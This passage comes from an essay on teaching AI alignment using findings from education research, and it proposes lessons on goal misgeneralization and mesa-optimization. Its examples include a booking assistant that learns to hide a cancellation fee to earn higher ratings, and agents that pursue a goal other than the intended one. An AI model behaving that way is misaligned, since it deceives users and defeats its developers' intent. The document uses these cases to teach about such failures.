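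Refutation texts are often longer than the texts they are compared with, but the extra length doesn't seem to explain why readers learn more from them. When the two texts differed in length by less than 10%, the average effect was 0.45.

A larger meta-analysis by Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, covered 71 articles, with 294 effects and 10,265 people. Refutation texts made readers' beliefs more accurate, with an average effect size of 0.37, or 0.36 when researchers measured change from a pretest. The texts had no significant effect on emotions or attitudes, although few studies measured either.

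Danielson and colleagues tested 26 moderators, features such as the subject or the readers' education that might make the effect larger or smaller. None made a significant difference, and they conclude that refutation works about equally well in a wide range of circumstances. That is hard to accept because they also estimate that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.53 to 1.26, so something makes a large difference even if none of the 26 moderators captures it. They acknowledge that some of their tests were weak. For example, the average effect was 0.61 for secondary pupils and 0.28 for younger children, but with nine studies of one group and four of the other, that gap could easily be due to chance.

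If the true effects follow a bell curve, that range implies that refutation does worse than an ordinary text in about a fifth of settings. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) warns against this type of inference. The method assumes a bell curve, and when that assumption implies that many true effects run in the wrong direction, the assumption may be wrong. So the range is good evidence that results vary, but weaker evidence that refutation often does harm.

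The meta-analysis also gives KReC less support than Danielson and colleagues suggest. They argue that because the effect varies so little with circumstances, it probably comes from something basic, such as holding two ideas in mind at once. But they had used KReC to predict that refutation texts would work better if they were more cohesive or concrete than the comparison text, and they found no sign of this. They had also expected larger effects in studies that excluded people who already had accurate beliefs, since the remaining participants would have more to revise. The average effects were almost the same, at 0.36 with this screening and 0.38 without it.

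### Missing studies

Averages can be too high if researchers publish only their successful trials. Schroeder and Kucera checked for this bias in several ways. One method uses the lopsided pattern of results to estimate how many unfavourable studies are missing, then fills them in. It added ten, which lowered the average from 0.41 to 0.28. Another test found no significant sign of this bias.

The average effect did vary by type of publication. It was 0.45 in journal articles but only 0.11 in dissertations, which universities usually make available whatever the result. The dissertation figure is very uncertain because it comes from just six comparisons. Danielson and colleagues searched harder for unpublished work and found a smaller gap, 0.39 for published studies and 0.31 for unpublished ones, which was not statistically significant. An average benefit of 0.3 to 0.4 therefore seems reasonable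 for science topics, with a real chance that it is somewhat lower.

### Why other averages are so different

Öner Armağan, Özer Keskin and Salman Akın (2017), in *Effectiveness of conceptual change texts*, reported a much larger average effect, which they give as 1.18 in one place and 1.20 in another. They pooled 42 studies that compared conceptual change texts with traditional teaching, nearly all lasting at least four weeks. In 16 of the studies, students used the texts alongside another method. Most of the studies used tests their researchers had written. The effect was larger when a researcher taught the class (1.38) than when the usual teacher did (1.06).

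So these students got a different course, often from someone who believed in it, while in the trials of refutation texts the two groups usually read much the same material. We therefore can't tell from the larger figure how much the refutation itself contributed. Öner Armağan and colleagues also misread that figure as "88% more success", when it means that the average student in the conceptual change group did better than about 88% of the comparison group.

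*Debunking*, an older meta-analysis of messages that counter misinformation, also found large effects, between 1.14 and 1.33. Yet much of the misinformation persisted after the correction, with effects between 0.75 and 1.06. The results are compatible because a correction can remove a large part of a false belief and still leave a large part behind.

A successful correction can look useless when what it achieved is confused with what it failed to achieve. A 2023 meta-analysis by Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracin concluded that attempts to correct misinformation about science were, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of only 0.11. In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on a research methods blog, Simmons (2025) objected that the meta-analysis had averaged what corrections achieved with what they failed to achieve.

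Suppose people rate a false claim at 10 out of 100, a fake article raises this to 50, and a correction brings it down to 25. The correction lowered belief by 25 points, but belief is still 15 points higher than at the start. Averaging these as +25 and −15 gives only +5, even though the correction undid more than half of the article's effect. When Simmons separated the two measures in the real data, he found an effect of 0.48 for correction and −0.39 for persistence.

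Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, also disputed the null result. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defended their decision to combine several types of study to judge how well debunking works. Simmons has the better argument on whether corrections change minds at all, but people who receive corrections clearly don't end up as though they had never met the false claim.

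Simmons also advises against citing his two separate averages, because each still combines very different studies. The same criticism applies, less strongly, to the averages for refutation texts. Those studies all compare two texts on the same subject, but the subjects range from isolated facts to topics as complicated as evolution. An average of 0.37 is evidence that adding a refutation usually helps, but we can't use it to predict the result of a lesson on alignment.

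### Whether refutation can backfire

Teachers sometimes worry that a refutation will strengthen the idea it is supposed to correct. Danielson and colleagues describe three ways in which researchers thought this could happen:

- **Overkill:** the writer piles up so many counterarguments that the simple wrong idea becomes more attractive.
- **Familiarity:** readers remember the misconception because they have just seen it again, and forget that it was false.
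- **Worldview:** readers defend the misconception because it supports something important to them, such as a religious belief.

They found no evidence of widespread backfire, and researchers who first raised the possibility now think such effects are rare and small. But an average can't rule them out for particular readers. The familiarity effect is a special concern for readers who have never had the misconception, because the refutation introduces them to it. The trial with trainee teachers couldn't test this because it left out the 35 people who didn't believe the myth. Studies without such screening found about the same average benefit, which is mildly reassuring.

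The worldview effect may matter most for alignment. Some of the politics students thought talk of "rogue AI" helps companies escape blame. A refutation that seemed to excuse the companies might lead those students to reject the technical point as well. A writer can avoid this by saying that developers are responsible for what their systems do, whether or not anyone intended it.

### A refutation for an alignment course

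This passage corrects the inference that an AI's understanding of what we want is enough to make it do what we want:

Many people think that a smarter AI would be safe because it would know what we meant, but an AI can know what people want without acting on it. Suppose a company trains a hotel-booking assistant by rewarding it for five-star ratings, and customers give more stars when they don't notice the cancellation fee. Each time the assistant leaves out the fee and gets five stars, training makes it more likely to leave it out again. A smarter assistant may understand that customers want to know about the fee, but leaving it out still earns more stars. An assistant does need to know what we mean to do it deliberately, but something must also make it act on that knowledge.

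| Part | Where it is | Why it is written this way |
|---|---|---|
| Misconception | First sentence | It includes the reason people give ("because it would know what we meant"), which is where the mistake lies. |
| Refutation | Second sentence | It rejects the inference. It doesn't deny that a smarter AI would know what we meant, which is often true. |
| Explanation | From "An AI can know" to "earn stars" | It describes a cause that readers can follow step by step, without giving the assistant any malice. |
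| Limit | Last two sentences | It keeps what is right in the original idea, so readers who have seen chatbots cope well with vague requests don't have to reject the whole passage. |

A teacher could turn this into a conceptual change text by first describing the hotel assistant, then asking whether a smarter model with the same training would mention the fee more often. Students would write down an answer before reading on.

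It is easy to write a more forceful version that is much worse:

Many people think a smarter AI would know what we meant. This is wrong because an AI trained to maximize reward doesn't necessarily understand our intent. Greater intelligence can make it more dangerous, because it gets better at finding ways to follow our instructions that we didn't intend.

This refutation also states a misconception, rejects it and gives a reason, but nearly every sentence after the first is wrong or goes too far. Current models often correctly infer what people mean. A system can learn from reward without wanting it. Greater capability sometimes makes a system more useful without making it more dangerous. The refutation would replace one misconception with several others in students who believed it, and give students who knew better good reason to distrust the teacher.

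The usual tests could make the bad refutation look better than the careful one. Suppose a teacher asks whether "a smarter AI would know what we meant" is true or false, and counts "false" as correct. Nearly all the students who read the bad refutation would answer "false", while those who read the careful one might reasonably answer "true".

Nobody seems to have tested refutation on beliefs about alignment in a trial. Bewersdorff and colleagues reviewed studies of learners' ideas about AI, not of how to correct them. Field's short readings didn't shift experts' views significantly, but they were general arguments about risk rather than refutations. A trial would need about 115 people in each group, roughly five times as many as Field had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.37.

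Such a trial should include at least two new cases. In one, a tutoring program is rewarded when pupils say they have understood, and it learns to give them the answers. In the other, a travel assistant books a flight to the wrong Birmingham because it has no information about the other one. Students would say whether we should expect greater capability alone to fix each problem. Someone who still has the misconception would say yes to both, and someone who believed the overstated version would say no to both. A student who had understood the careful passage would say yes only for the flight.

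## Teaching a new category, and using analogies

A refutation corrects one belief at a time. If Chi is right that some students put a whole subject in the wrong category of process, they will misread each correction too, so a teacher should teach the right category first. In *Individualistic and collective causal knowledge structures for understanding sequential and emergent processes*, Chi (2023) gives the example of children who think a whale is a fish. They change their minds easily when told it's a mammal, because they already know what mammals are. Most students have no such category for emergent processes, in which many similar interactions produce a pattern that none of them directs.

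### Teaching the category before the topic

James Slotta tested this idea in his doctoral research with Chi. Slotta and Chi (1996), in *Understanding Constraint-Based Processes*, described the experiment at a conference, and a journal version followed in 2006. The 22 undergraduates had studied no science at university. They first tried eight problems about simple circuits, such as whether a bulb dims when someone switches on a second one. One group then spent about two hours on a text that never mentioned electricity. It used animations of air lifting a piston and of one liquid diffusing through another to teach four features of "equilibration processes":

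- They have no clear chain of cause and effect.
- Their parts interact under several constraints and approach a balance.
- Some of what we observe is the combined effect of many small, independent processes happening at once.
- They have no beginning or end, and continue even at equilibrium.

The control group read a textbook passage of similar difficulty about gases and fluids. In a second session, everyone read the same material on electricity and tried the circuit problems again. The trained group gained 29% and the control group 8%. The trained students also stopped describing current as a substance that bulbs use up and mostly described it as a process involving the whole circuit.

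The result is impressive for four hours' work, but the experiment was very small. The trained group also had animations, while the control group only read. Nearly all the change in how students described current came from those who scored highest on a test of the training. This fits the theory, but good readers may also have learned more from both texts. The training described the parts of a system as "seeking equilibrium", and an alignment teacher would want to avoid language that implies purpose in this way.

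Yang, Santiago Roman and colleagues (2010) tried a similar method in *Repairing Student Misconceptions Using Ontology Training*, randomly assigning 60 engineering students to two groups. The trained group learned to tell sequential processes, such as building a skyscraper, from emergent ones, such as a doorway jamming when everyone in a crowd tries to get through, and then studied diffusion as an emergent process. The control group learned about the nature of science and studied diffusion without the new category. Both groups then had identical lessons on heat transfer and on microfluidics, the flow of fluids through tiny channels.

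| Topic | Measure | Trained group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Score out of 19 | 15.40 | 13.87 |
| Heat transfer | Gain on an 18-question test | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Microfluidics | Score out of 5 | 3.60 | 2.77 |

The differences for diffusion and microfluidics were statistically significant, with effect sizes just under 0.6. There was no real difference for heat transfer. Yang and colleagues suggest that the students' earlier courses on heat may have interfered, or that the questions were poor. The first explanation would be a problem for the method, which is supposed to help with ideas that have survived earlier teaching.

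The trained students changed their language much more than their answers. On average, they used the language of emergent processes in 17 of 22 explanations about diffusion, compared with 3 in the control group, but they got only one or two more multiple-choice questions right than the control group did. Gupta and colleagues had already objected to inferring people's categories from their words. An alignment teacher should likewise be careful not to assume that a student who says "base optimizer" in every answer has learned the new category.

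### How far the category carries over

This method is attractive mainly because one lesson on the category might help with many topics, but the evidence that it does is weak. Chi and colleagues reported in 2012 that teaching the category improved middle school students' understanding of diffusion.

In *Student Learning of Emergent Science Processes Using the PAIR-C Framework*, VanBibber, Lai and colleagues (2020) compared 20 students who learned about diffusion and natural selection through the category of emergent processes with 17 who had ordinary lessons. The first group did better on diffusion. It did no better on natural selection, which the lessons had also covered, or on osmosis and the formation of new species, which tested whether students could apply what they had learned to new topics.

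Results for simulations of natural selection are mixed. *Designing Simulation Module to Diagnose Misconceptions in Learning Natural Selection* found no significant difference in test results among 28 high school students, although their answers to questions during the simulation did differ. *Investigating the Efficacy of an Ontological Framework for Teaching Natural Selection* (Su, Chi and colleagues, 2023) found that students who used a simulation built around the category gave better causal explanations than those who used an ordinary one.

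Chi or Slotta helped to write nearly all these papers, and the groups were small. IES's *Teaching the Crosscutting Concept of Emergent Cause-and-Effect to Overcome Misconceptions* (2015), the record of a US government grant of about $1.5 million, describes plans for a larger trial, a pilot study in about 26 classrooms, but none of the publications it lists appears to report the results. Slotta himself has become less sure of the approach. In an account of his career, Slotta (2010) wonders whether learning is really so mechanical that students only need the right category first.

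### Confronting purpose in lessons on evolution

Natural selection is probably the closest well-studied subject to the training of AI models. Both can produce something that works well through many small changes, without foresight. In both cases, people are tempted to say that the result appeared because something needed it.

Young children can learn the basic idea of natural selection. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues wrote a picture book about piloses, imaginary animals whose noses vary in width. When their food becomes harder to reach, those with thin noses eat better, live longer and have more young, so after many generations most piloses have thin noses. In experiments published in 2014, children aged 5 to 8 could apply this explanation to other imaginary animals, and still could three months later. The researchers compared the children's answers before and after the book, so the experiments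 don't show whether it works better than another good book.

Elgamal, Brown and Kelemen (2026), in *Explaining “Why” Matters*, used an animated version of the book with 127 American elementary school teachers. All of them watched it, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three follow-ups:

- **Control:** three minutes of general advice on teaching natural selection.
- **Refutation:** ten minutes that included examples of students' purpose-based mistakes and why they are wrong.
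- **Refutation and its source:** the same ten minutes, after seven more on why people find purpose-based explanations so natural.

At first, 59% of the teachers expressed a misconception when explaining how an imaginary animal had changed. Afterwards, 24% did, with no significant difference between the groups, so the story itself may have been enough. A harder test used questions about finches and lizards that looked nothing like the story:

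| Group | Before (out of 15) | After (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 8.02 | 9.14 |
| Refutation | 7.33 | 9.52 |
| Refutation and its source | 7.86 | 10.71 |

On this test, only the third group did significantly better than the control group. But it didn't do significantly better than the second group, so we can't tell from this trial whether explaining the source of a mistake adds anything to refuting it. The third group also had seven more minutes of teaching, and everyone took the test immediately afterward. Elgamal and colleagues argue that extra time would have improved results on the easier test too, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out extra time as an explanation for the third group's result.

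Over a semester, the professor of a course on evolution and human health at a US college taught students what teleological reasoning is and gave them quizzes in which they had to find and rewrite purpose-based statements. Students also looked for such statements in their reading and in what the professor said. Among the 48 students with complete results, average agreement with unwarranted purpose-based explanations fell from 3.0 to 2.0 on a five-point scale, and average understanding of natural selection rose from 9.0 to 10.3 out of 14. Students in the same professor's physiology course didn't change significantly, but that course didn't set out to teach evolution, so the comparison can't separate the effect of challenging purpose-based reasoning from the effect of studying evolution.

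Even so, 71% of the students on the evolution course wrote that they still found it hard to think of evolution as having no purpose. The course followed advice from Leonardo González Galli and colleagues, who want students to know what purpose-based (teleological) reasoning is, recognise when it is appropriate, and control their own use of it. They don't expect teachers to eliminate it. *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize Biology* goes further and predicts that suppressing this reasoning will make it return in a worse form. Its support is mostly a comparison with drug prohibition and abstinence-only sex education, which is weak evidence about biology lessons.

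*Students’ “teleological misconceptions” in evolution education* distinguishes two readings of the claim that eagles have wings because wings let them fly. The claim is correct if it means that wings spread because they gave earlier birds an advantage, but wrong if it means that eagles got wings because they needed them. The same distinction separates the harmless and risky readings of "the model learned to please its raters".

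In *Teleological reasoning, not acceptance of evolution, impacts students' ability to learn*, Barnes, Evans and colleagues (2017) found that purpose-based reasoning affected how well students learned natural selection, but acceptance of evolution did not. If alignment is similar, students who think their teacher exaggerates the risk of AI could still learn how training produces unintended goals.

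### Bridging analogies

A bridging analogy builds on something students already get right, unlike Chi's method, which gives them a category they lack. John Clement, who studies physics teaching, developed bridging analogies for problems such as a book lying on a table. Physicists say the table pushes up on the book, but many students think a table can't push and is merely in the way.

Clement's lesson starts with a hand pressing down on a spring. Students readily accept that the spring pushes back, which makes it a good anchor, the case they already understand. But many don't think a table is anything like a spring, so the teacher adds cases in between:

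1. A hand presses on a spring.
2. A book rests on a block of foam.
3. A book rests on a thin board, which bends.
4. A book rests on a table, whose atoms behave as if springs joined them.

At each step, the class discusses whether the new case works like the previous one. In 1993, Clement reported that classes taught this way had much larger gains on mechanics tests than comparison classes. The lessons also included a lot of discussion, so the results don't show how much the analogies contributed. David Brown and Clement had earlier studied individual tutoring sessions, some of which failed. They concluded that presenting an analogy may not be enough, because the student also has to accept that the two cases are alike.

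Chi objects that bridging deals with only one concept at a time, and that students will fit the new idea into the wrong category. That is less of a problem for the table, which does behave like a very stiff spring. It could be a serious problem when an analogy's anchor and target belong to different categories, as when a teacher compares gradient descent to a person pursuing a goal. Slotta and Chi removed the familiar comparison between electric current and water from their electricity text, but they did so for both groups, so their experiment can't show whether the comparison does any harm.

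### Evolution as an analogy for training

The most common analogy for inner misalignment is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who use contraception. Similarly, the argument goes, training can select a model for one thing and leave it pursuing another. The parts correspond roughly as follows:

| Evolution | Training | How well they match |
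|---|---|---|
| Genes | Parameters | Disputed, because genes build a brain that then does most of its learning during life |
| Random mutation, then differences in survival and reproduction | A calculated change to every parameter | Poorly, though both work by small steps |
| Reproductive fitness | Loss or reward | Poorly, because a program calculates the loss and uses it |
| The environment of our ancestors | Training data | Well |
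| A world with sweet shops and contraception | Situations that training didn't cover | Well |
| A person's desires | A model's own objective, if it has one | Well, if the model has one |
| No designer | Developers who choose the data and reward, and can run tests and retrain | Not at all |

The third row causes the most confusion. If a wood has 100 green beetles and 100 brown ones, and birds find the green ones more easily, the next generation might have 80 green beetles and 120 brown. Selection in this wood favours brown wing cases. The brown beetles are 1.5 times as fit, but that number is our summary of what happened, and nothing in the wood calculates or uses it. Kaj Sotala made this point in a 2023 LessWrong post, arguing that fitness measures the strength of selection and isn't its target. On this view, people who use contraception haven't abandoned a goal set by evolution, because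 there was no such goal.

In training, a program does calculate and use a number. A teacher who says "evolution wanted us to reproduce, but we learned to want other things" misdescribes evolution and encourages the same mistake about training.

Supporters of the analogy can accept this and still say that it shows something important, because the only process known to have produced human intelligence selected heavily on one measure and produced creatures that care about other things. Critics reply that one case can't show how often this happens, and that developers can do things evolution couldn't, such as changing the reward when they see a problem.

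Quintin Pope, another critic, argues that the usual comparison is wrong to match training with evolution. Evolution shaped the brain's learning machinery, and each person then learned most of their values. If training corresponds instead to learning during life, then contraception is weak evidence about whether training can give a model the intended goal. Supporters can answer that developers, like evolution, select mostly by results and can't yet reliably read a system's goals. People still disagree about how much weight the analogy deserves.

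CoinRun shows that an AI system can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, so that claim no longer depends on the analogy with evolution. Evolution is still a vivid illustration, but it makes a poor anchor, because an anchor has to be something students already understand. If most of the teachers in Elgamal and colleagues' study began with a misconception about natural selection, students who hear "training is like evolution" may well conclude that training also gives systems what they need.

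Selective breeding is probably a better starting point. Much like a developer, a farmer who breeds from the cows that give the most milk has a purpose, keeps a record and can change the rule for choosing which cows to breed. Few people would think the cows are trying to give more milk.

### What genie and paperclip stories leave out

In a typical genie story, the genie gets its goal from a wish that a person says aloud, so listeners naturally conclude that the wish needed better wording. The story has no training stage where the genie could acquire a goal that nobody stated.

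The usual paperclip story has the same gap when it begins with someone telling an AI to make paperclips. Chatbots may reinforce this picture, because users see the system act on their requests but not the training that shaped its behaviour months earlier.

The politics students objected that a capable system would have the common sense not to turn people into paperclips. That is a sensible objection to a story about a misunderstood instruction, but it doesn't apply to one in which nobody asked for paperclips, because there is no request to misunderstand.

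A teacher could tell two versions:

- **The instruction.** A factory owner tells an AI to make as many paperclips as possible. It does so, and ruins the company by filling warehouses with paperclips that nobody will buy.
- **The training.** A factory owner trains an AI by rewarding it for profit. During training, every extra box of paperclips sells, so making more always brings more profit. Later, demand collapses. The AI keeps making paperclips and fills the warehouses.

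Students then say whether a more careful instruction would have prevented each outcome. It would have in the first version, for example if the owner had asked for profit. In the second, the owner did choose profit, but the AI had no training in a market where extra paperclips don't sell. The second AI might still have learned to pursue profit, since its training fitted both goals. Both versions are deliberately dull, because a story about the end of the world invites an argument about its plausibility before anyone has discussed how the AI got its goal.

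### An untested lesson on mesa-optimization

This lesson combines category teaching with a bridging analogy. Nobody has tried it on students. It is for people who already know that training adjusts parameters to improve a score, and it should take under an hour.

1. **Start with the cows.** Students explain why milk yields rise even though no cow is trying to produce more.
2. **Move to dogs.** A breeder who wants to sell hunting dogs breeds from those that bring back the most ducks. After many generations the dogs are eager to fetch, and will find a way round a fence to do it. Selection has produced animals with an aim of their own, and it isn't the breeder's aim, which is to sell dogs.
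3. **Train a robot by hand.** Each group gets a delivery robot on paper, with two unlabelled dials and a table of scores. Students turn one dial by one notch and keep the change only if the score rises. The first dial has four settings, which score 10, 12, 15 and 19 parcels an hour. The second has two settings, which never affect the score. Half the groups start with it on the left and half on the right.
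4. **Reveal the labels.** The first dial sets how many moves ahead the robot compares possible routes. At zero it follows fixed rules. The second sets what counts as a good route, which is one that ends at the loading bay (left) or under a green lamp (right). In every training warehouse the lamp hangs over the bay.

Every group has now turned the first dial all the way up and built a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that uses its own criterion to search for actions. Half of these robots have the wrong criterion. No student decided to build a search or to make a robot go toward lamps.

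The teacher then compares what the students did with how a programmer would have written the same robot:

| | A programmer writes the search | Updates select the search |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the next change | What the programmer expects it to do later | Its effect on the score now |
| A half-built part that doesn't help yet | The programmer can keep it and finish it | The updates have no reason to keep it |
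| Source of the robot's criterion | The programmer writes it | Whatever setting the updates leave in place |

To demonstrate the second row, the teacher can give one group a first dial that scores 10, 9, 15 and 19. That group gets stuck at 10, because the first notch lowers the score and the rule doesn't let anyone look further.

Students should also hear where the exercise differs from real training. The teacher designed the dials, so a search was available from the start. A real training algorithm adjusts all the parameters together, and nobody labels the parameters afterwards. The exercise shows that selection by score can produce a search, but not how often this happens in large models.

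A fair trial would give two classes the same exercise and the same amount of teaching, but show only one class the comparison between programmer and updates. It should not give marks for vocabulary, because Yang and colleagues' students picked up new words so easily. One question might describe a different robot, whose training has just increased its memory from two rooms to three, and ask why the increase happened. A student who answers that the robot will need the memory in larger buildings still thinks that training plans ahead, while one who answers that remembering three rooms raised its score in the buildings where it trained has understood the lesson.

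## Prediction, experiment and discussion in alignment courses

In the dial exercise, students build a mesa-optimizer before the teacher tells them what one is. Physics and mathematics teachers have tested several methods that also have students commit to an answer or attempt a problem before hearing the explanation. Alignment courses already use experiments, votes and discussion, but they often don't ask students to commit to an answer first.

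### Predict, observe, explain

Richard White and Richard Gunstone described this method in a 1992 book on finding out what students understand. A teacher sets up an experiment and takes the class through three steps:

1. **Predict.** Each student writes down what will happen and why.
2. **Observe.** The teacher runs the experiment, and students write down what they see.
3. **Explain.** Students account for any difference between the prediction and the result.

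Students have to explain their predictions because two people can expect the same result for different reasons, as Ben and Carla did with the maze agent. Writing the prediction down also makes it harder to claim afterwards that the result was obvious.

Catherine Crouch, Eric Mazur and colleagues tested the value of predicting in a study published in 2004. They varied how groups of Harvard students saw the same physics demonstrations, then asked about the same situations in a test at the end of the term:

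| What students did | Correct outcome | Correct explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Saw no demonstration | 61% | 22% |
| Watched it | 70% | 24% |
| Predicted, then watched | 77% | 30% |
| Predicted, watched and discussed | 82% | 32% |

Students who only watched the demonstration could explain the physics hardly any better than students who hadn't seen it. Asking students to predict the result first took about two more minutes and helped noticeably more than watching alone. But about two thirds of the students who completed every step still couldn't explain the result, so students need a good explanation as well as a good demonstration.

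In a 2013 study, Mazur and other colleagues found that about one in five student observations of a demonstration didn't match its outcome. Students were roughly a fifth more likely to observe the outcome correctly if they had made a prediction first, whether or not the prediction was right.

Others see the result and explain it away, in the ways Posner and colleagues listed. A student whose prediction fails can blame the equipment or decide that the case was special. The teacher needs to anticipate the likely excuses and have a quick experiment ready for each. The method also fails when students know too little to have a reason for their prediction, because a wrong guess gives them nothing to revise.

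### Peer instruction

Mazur began using peer instruction in his introductory physics course in 1991, after discovering that students who could solve textbook problems often missed simple questions about forces. It works like this:

1. The teacher explains an idea briefly and asks a multiple-choice question about it.
2. Students think alone for a minute or two and vote.
3. They spend a few minutes trying to persuade their neighbours.
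4. They vote again.
5. The teacher gives the answer and explains it.

Crouch and Mazur published ten years of results in 2001. Students took the Force Concept Inventory at the start and end of the course, and the researchers calculated each class's normalised gain, the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

normalised gain = (average after − average before) / (100 − average before)

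A class that goes from 40% to 70% has a normalised gain of 0.5, which is different from the effect size g. Mazur's class had a normalised gain of 0.25 in 1990, when he gave ordinary lectures, and 0.49 in 1991. By 1997, after further changes to the course, the gain was 0.74.

The students differed from year to year, and Mazur was also improving other parts of his course. But another Harvard physics course, which used less mathematics, had a gain of 0.65 in a year with peer instruction, 0.40 in a later year with traditional teaching, and 0.63 when peer instruction returned. The difference is about as large as the rise in Mazur's own course from 1990 to 1991, so that rise is less likely to have been a coincidence.

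Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 introductory physics courses with about 6,500 students. The 14 traditional courses had an average normalised gain of 0.23, and the 48 courses with "interactive engagement" averaged 0.48. Hake relied on teachers to send him their results, and teachers whose new methods had failed had less reason to do so. The interactive courses also used a variety of methods, so the comparison doesn't show which ones worked. A 2014 meta-analysis by Scott Freeman and colleagues also found that active learning raised scores on exams and concept inventories across undergraduate science, engineering and mathematics, by an average of 0.47 standard deviations.

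Crouch and Mazur also recorded how votes changed. In one term, 32% of answers went from wrong to right during discussion and 6% went from right to wrong. Another 40% were right both times, and 22% were wrong both times.

In a genetics course in 2009, Michelle Smith and colleagues tested whether students do better after discussion only because they copy a confident neighbour. They added a new question on the same idea, which students answered alone before hearing the answer to the first one. On average, 52% were right on the first question before discussing it and 68% afterwards. On the new question, 73% were right, and they couldn't have copied those answers from a neighbour.

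Crouch and Mazur found that discussion works best when between 35% and 70% of the first votes are correct. If students talk in random groups of three and 10% of the class has the right answer, only about 27% of the groups will include someone who has it. If half the class has it, about 88% will. When very few students are right, the teacher should explain the idea again before they discuss it.

The question also needs a correct answer, as "Does it follow from the training that the robot will go to the loading bay?" does. A second vote on "Will advanced AI deceive its developers?" would only show who was more persuasive, because that question doesn't have a correct answer yet.

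### Attempting the problem first

Manu Kapur, who studies how people learn mathematics, calls another method productive failure. Before anyone teaches them how to solve a problem, students try to solve it in as many ways as they can. The teacher then compares their attempts with one another and with the standard solution, and teaches the idea behind that solution.

Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 166 comparisons, from 53 studies, between students who attempted problems before instruction and students who had instruction first. Starting with the problem had an average effect of g = 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). The average was as high as 0.58 in studies that closely followed the principles of productive failure. Adjusting for unpublished studies raised the average to 0.87, but such adjustments usually lower an average, so 0.36 is the safer figure.

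The method doesn't suit everyone. Children in grades 2 to 5 tended to do better with instruction first, and so did students learning general skills instead of a particular subject. Students also need to know enough to make a serious attempt, so people who have never heard of reward or training would learn little from failing to fix an AI system.

For people who do know the basics, CoinRun makes a good problem. The teacher describes the training levels and the reward, and tells them that the finished agent ignores coins that lie elsewhere. They have fifteen minutes to change the reward so that the next agent will go for the coin. Likely proposals include:

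- **A bigger reward for the coin.** Going to the right-hand end still earns just as much, because that is where the coin is.
- **A penalty for walking past a coin.** The coin always lies next to the end wall, so the agent never gets the penalty in training.
- **A small reward for each step towards the coin.** Each of those steps is also a step to the right.

Every proposal fails because the two behaviours coincide in the training levels. The teacher can then move some coins and ask which proposals would now make a difference. Students who had been told at the start that the levels were at fault might have accepted this without seeing why a better reward couldn't help.

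### A lesson with the coin

The following lesson combines prediction with voting and should take about an hour. Nobody has tried it on students. It uses a corridor much simpler than CoinRun, so students can inspect every number in the agent.

The agent starts in the middle of the corridor, 20 squares from each end, and can see five squares in each direction. A run ends when it reaches the coin or either end. At each move, it steps right with this probability, and otherwise steps left:

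probability of stepping right = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + c × s))

Here s is 1 if the agent sees a coin on its right, −1 if it sees one on its left, and 0 if it sees none. The weight a always applies, while the coin weight c applies only when a coin is in view. Both weights start at 0, so at first the agent is equally likely to step either way. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end and earns the agent a reward of 1. A policy-gradient program adjusts the weights.

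Suppose training ends with a = 4 and c = 1. (A teacher would have to run the program beforehand to find the real values.) The agent then behaves as follows:

| What the agent sees | a + c × s | Probability of stepping right |
|---|---|---|
| No coin | 4 | 0.98 |
| Coin on the right | 5 | 0.99 |
| Coin on the left | 3 | 0.95 |

The teacher keeps the weights hidden until the fifth step:

1. **Train.** Students see the reward rule and watch the agent go from wandering about to collecting the coin nearly every time.
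2. **Predict.** The teacher moves the coin to three squares left of the start, where the agent can see it. Students write down what the agent will do and why, then vote.
3. **Discuss.** They compare reasons with a neighbour and vote again.
4. **Run.** The class watches 20 runs. With these weights, the agent would reach the coin less than once in 8,000 runs. It almost always walks away from the coin to the empty end of the corridor.
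5. **Explain.** The teacher reveals the weights. Students write a few sentences on why the agent went right, without using "want", "try", "know", "goal" or "in order to".

A good explanation might read: "In training, every rewarded run ended 20 squares to the right, and the coin was in view only near the end. The updates raised the constant weight more than the coin weight. With a coin on the left, the total is still 3, so the agent steps right 95% of the time."

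The ban on purpose words lasts for one paragraph. Gupta and colleagues may well be right that students need to be able to switch between ways of talking, and the exercise checks whether they can. Some students will get around the ban by writing that the agent "prefers" the right. The teacher can ask them what happened in training to make the agent move right.

The teacher should also be ready for students who explain the result away:

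| Excuse | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't notice the coin | Compare its moves with and without a coin on the left | The coin lowers the probability of stepping right from 0.98 to 0.95, so it does have an effect |
| It needed more training | Train until both weights have doubled | The probability of stepping right rises from 0.95 to 0.998 |
| The reward was faulty | Print every reward from training | The agent got 1 for each coin and nothing for anything else |
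| A proper AI wouldn't do this | Show recordings of the CoinRun agent | A neural network that avoids obstacles does the same |

The check on training is worth its own vote, especially if many students have heard of CoinRun and predicted the original result. Students predict whether doubling the weight on everything makes the agent more or less likely to turn towards the coin. Many will probably expect more training to help.

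A class that sees only this agent may conclude that AI systems always learn the wrong goal. To prevent this, the teacher trains a second agent with the coin three squares to the left of the start in half of the levels and three squares to the right in the other half. Moving right earns this agent the reward only half the time, so the updates favour the coin weight. Students predict what the agent will do and then watch it go to the coin.

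A month later, the teacher could test transfer with a wildlife camera that learned when to take pictures. In training, it was rewarded for photographing foxes, which never appeared by day and were the only animals that moved after dark. Students predict whether the camera will photograph a badger at night. The correct answer is that the training doesn't determine this, and a student who is sure that it will has overgeneralized from the coin lesson.

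### What alignment courses do

BlueDot Impact's alignment course has consisted of readings, exercises and weekly discussions in small online groups, followed by a project. In *Curriculum development retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, Jones (2024) reports that participants particularly liked an activity in which each person researches a topic, explains it to someone else and then discusses it with the group. Participants also voted on statements about AI, but agreed with one another "probably too much", so the staff looked for more controversial ones.

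A lopsided vote is a problem in peer instruction too. A teacher who wants to correct a misconception needs a question that has a definite answer and that about half the group gets wrong, rather than a controversial one.

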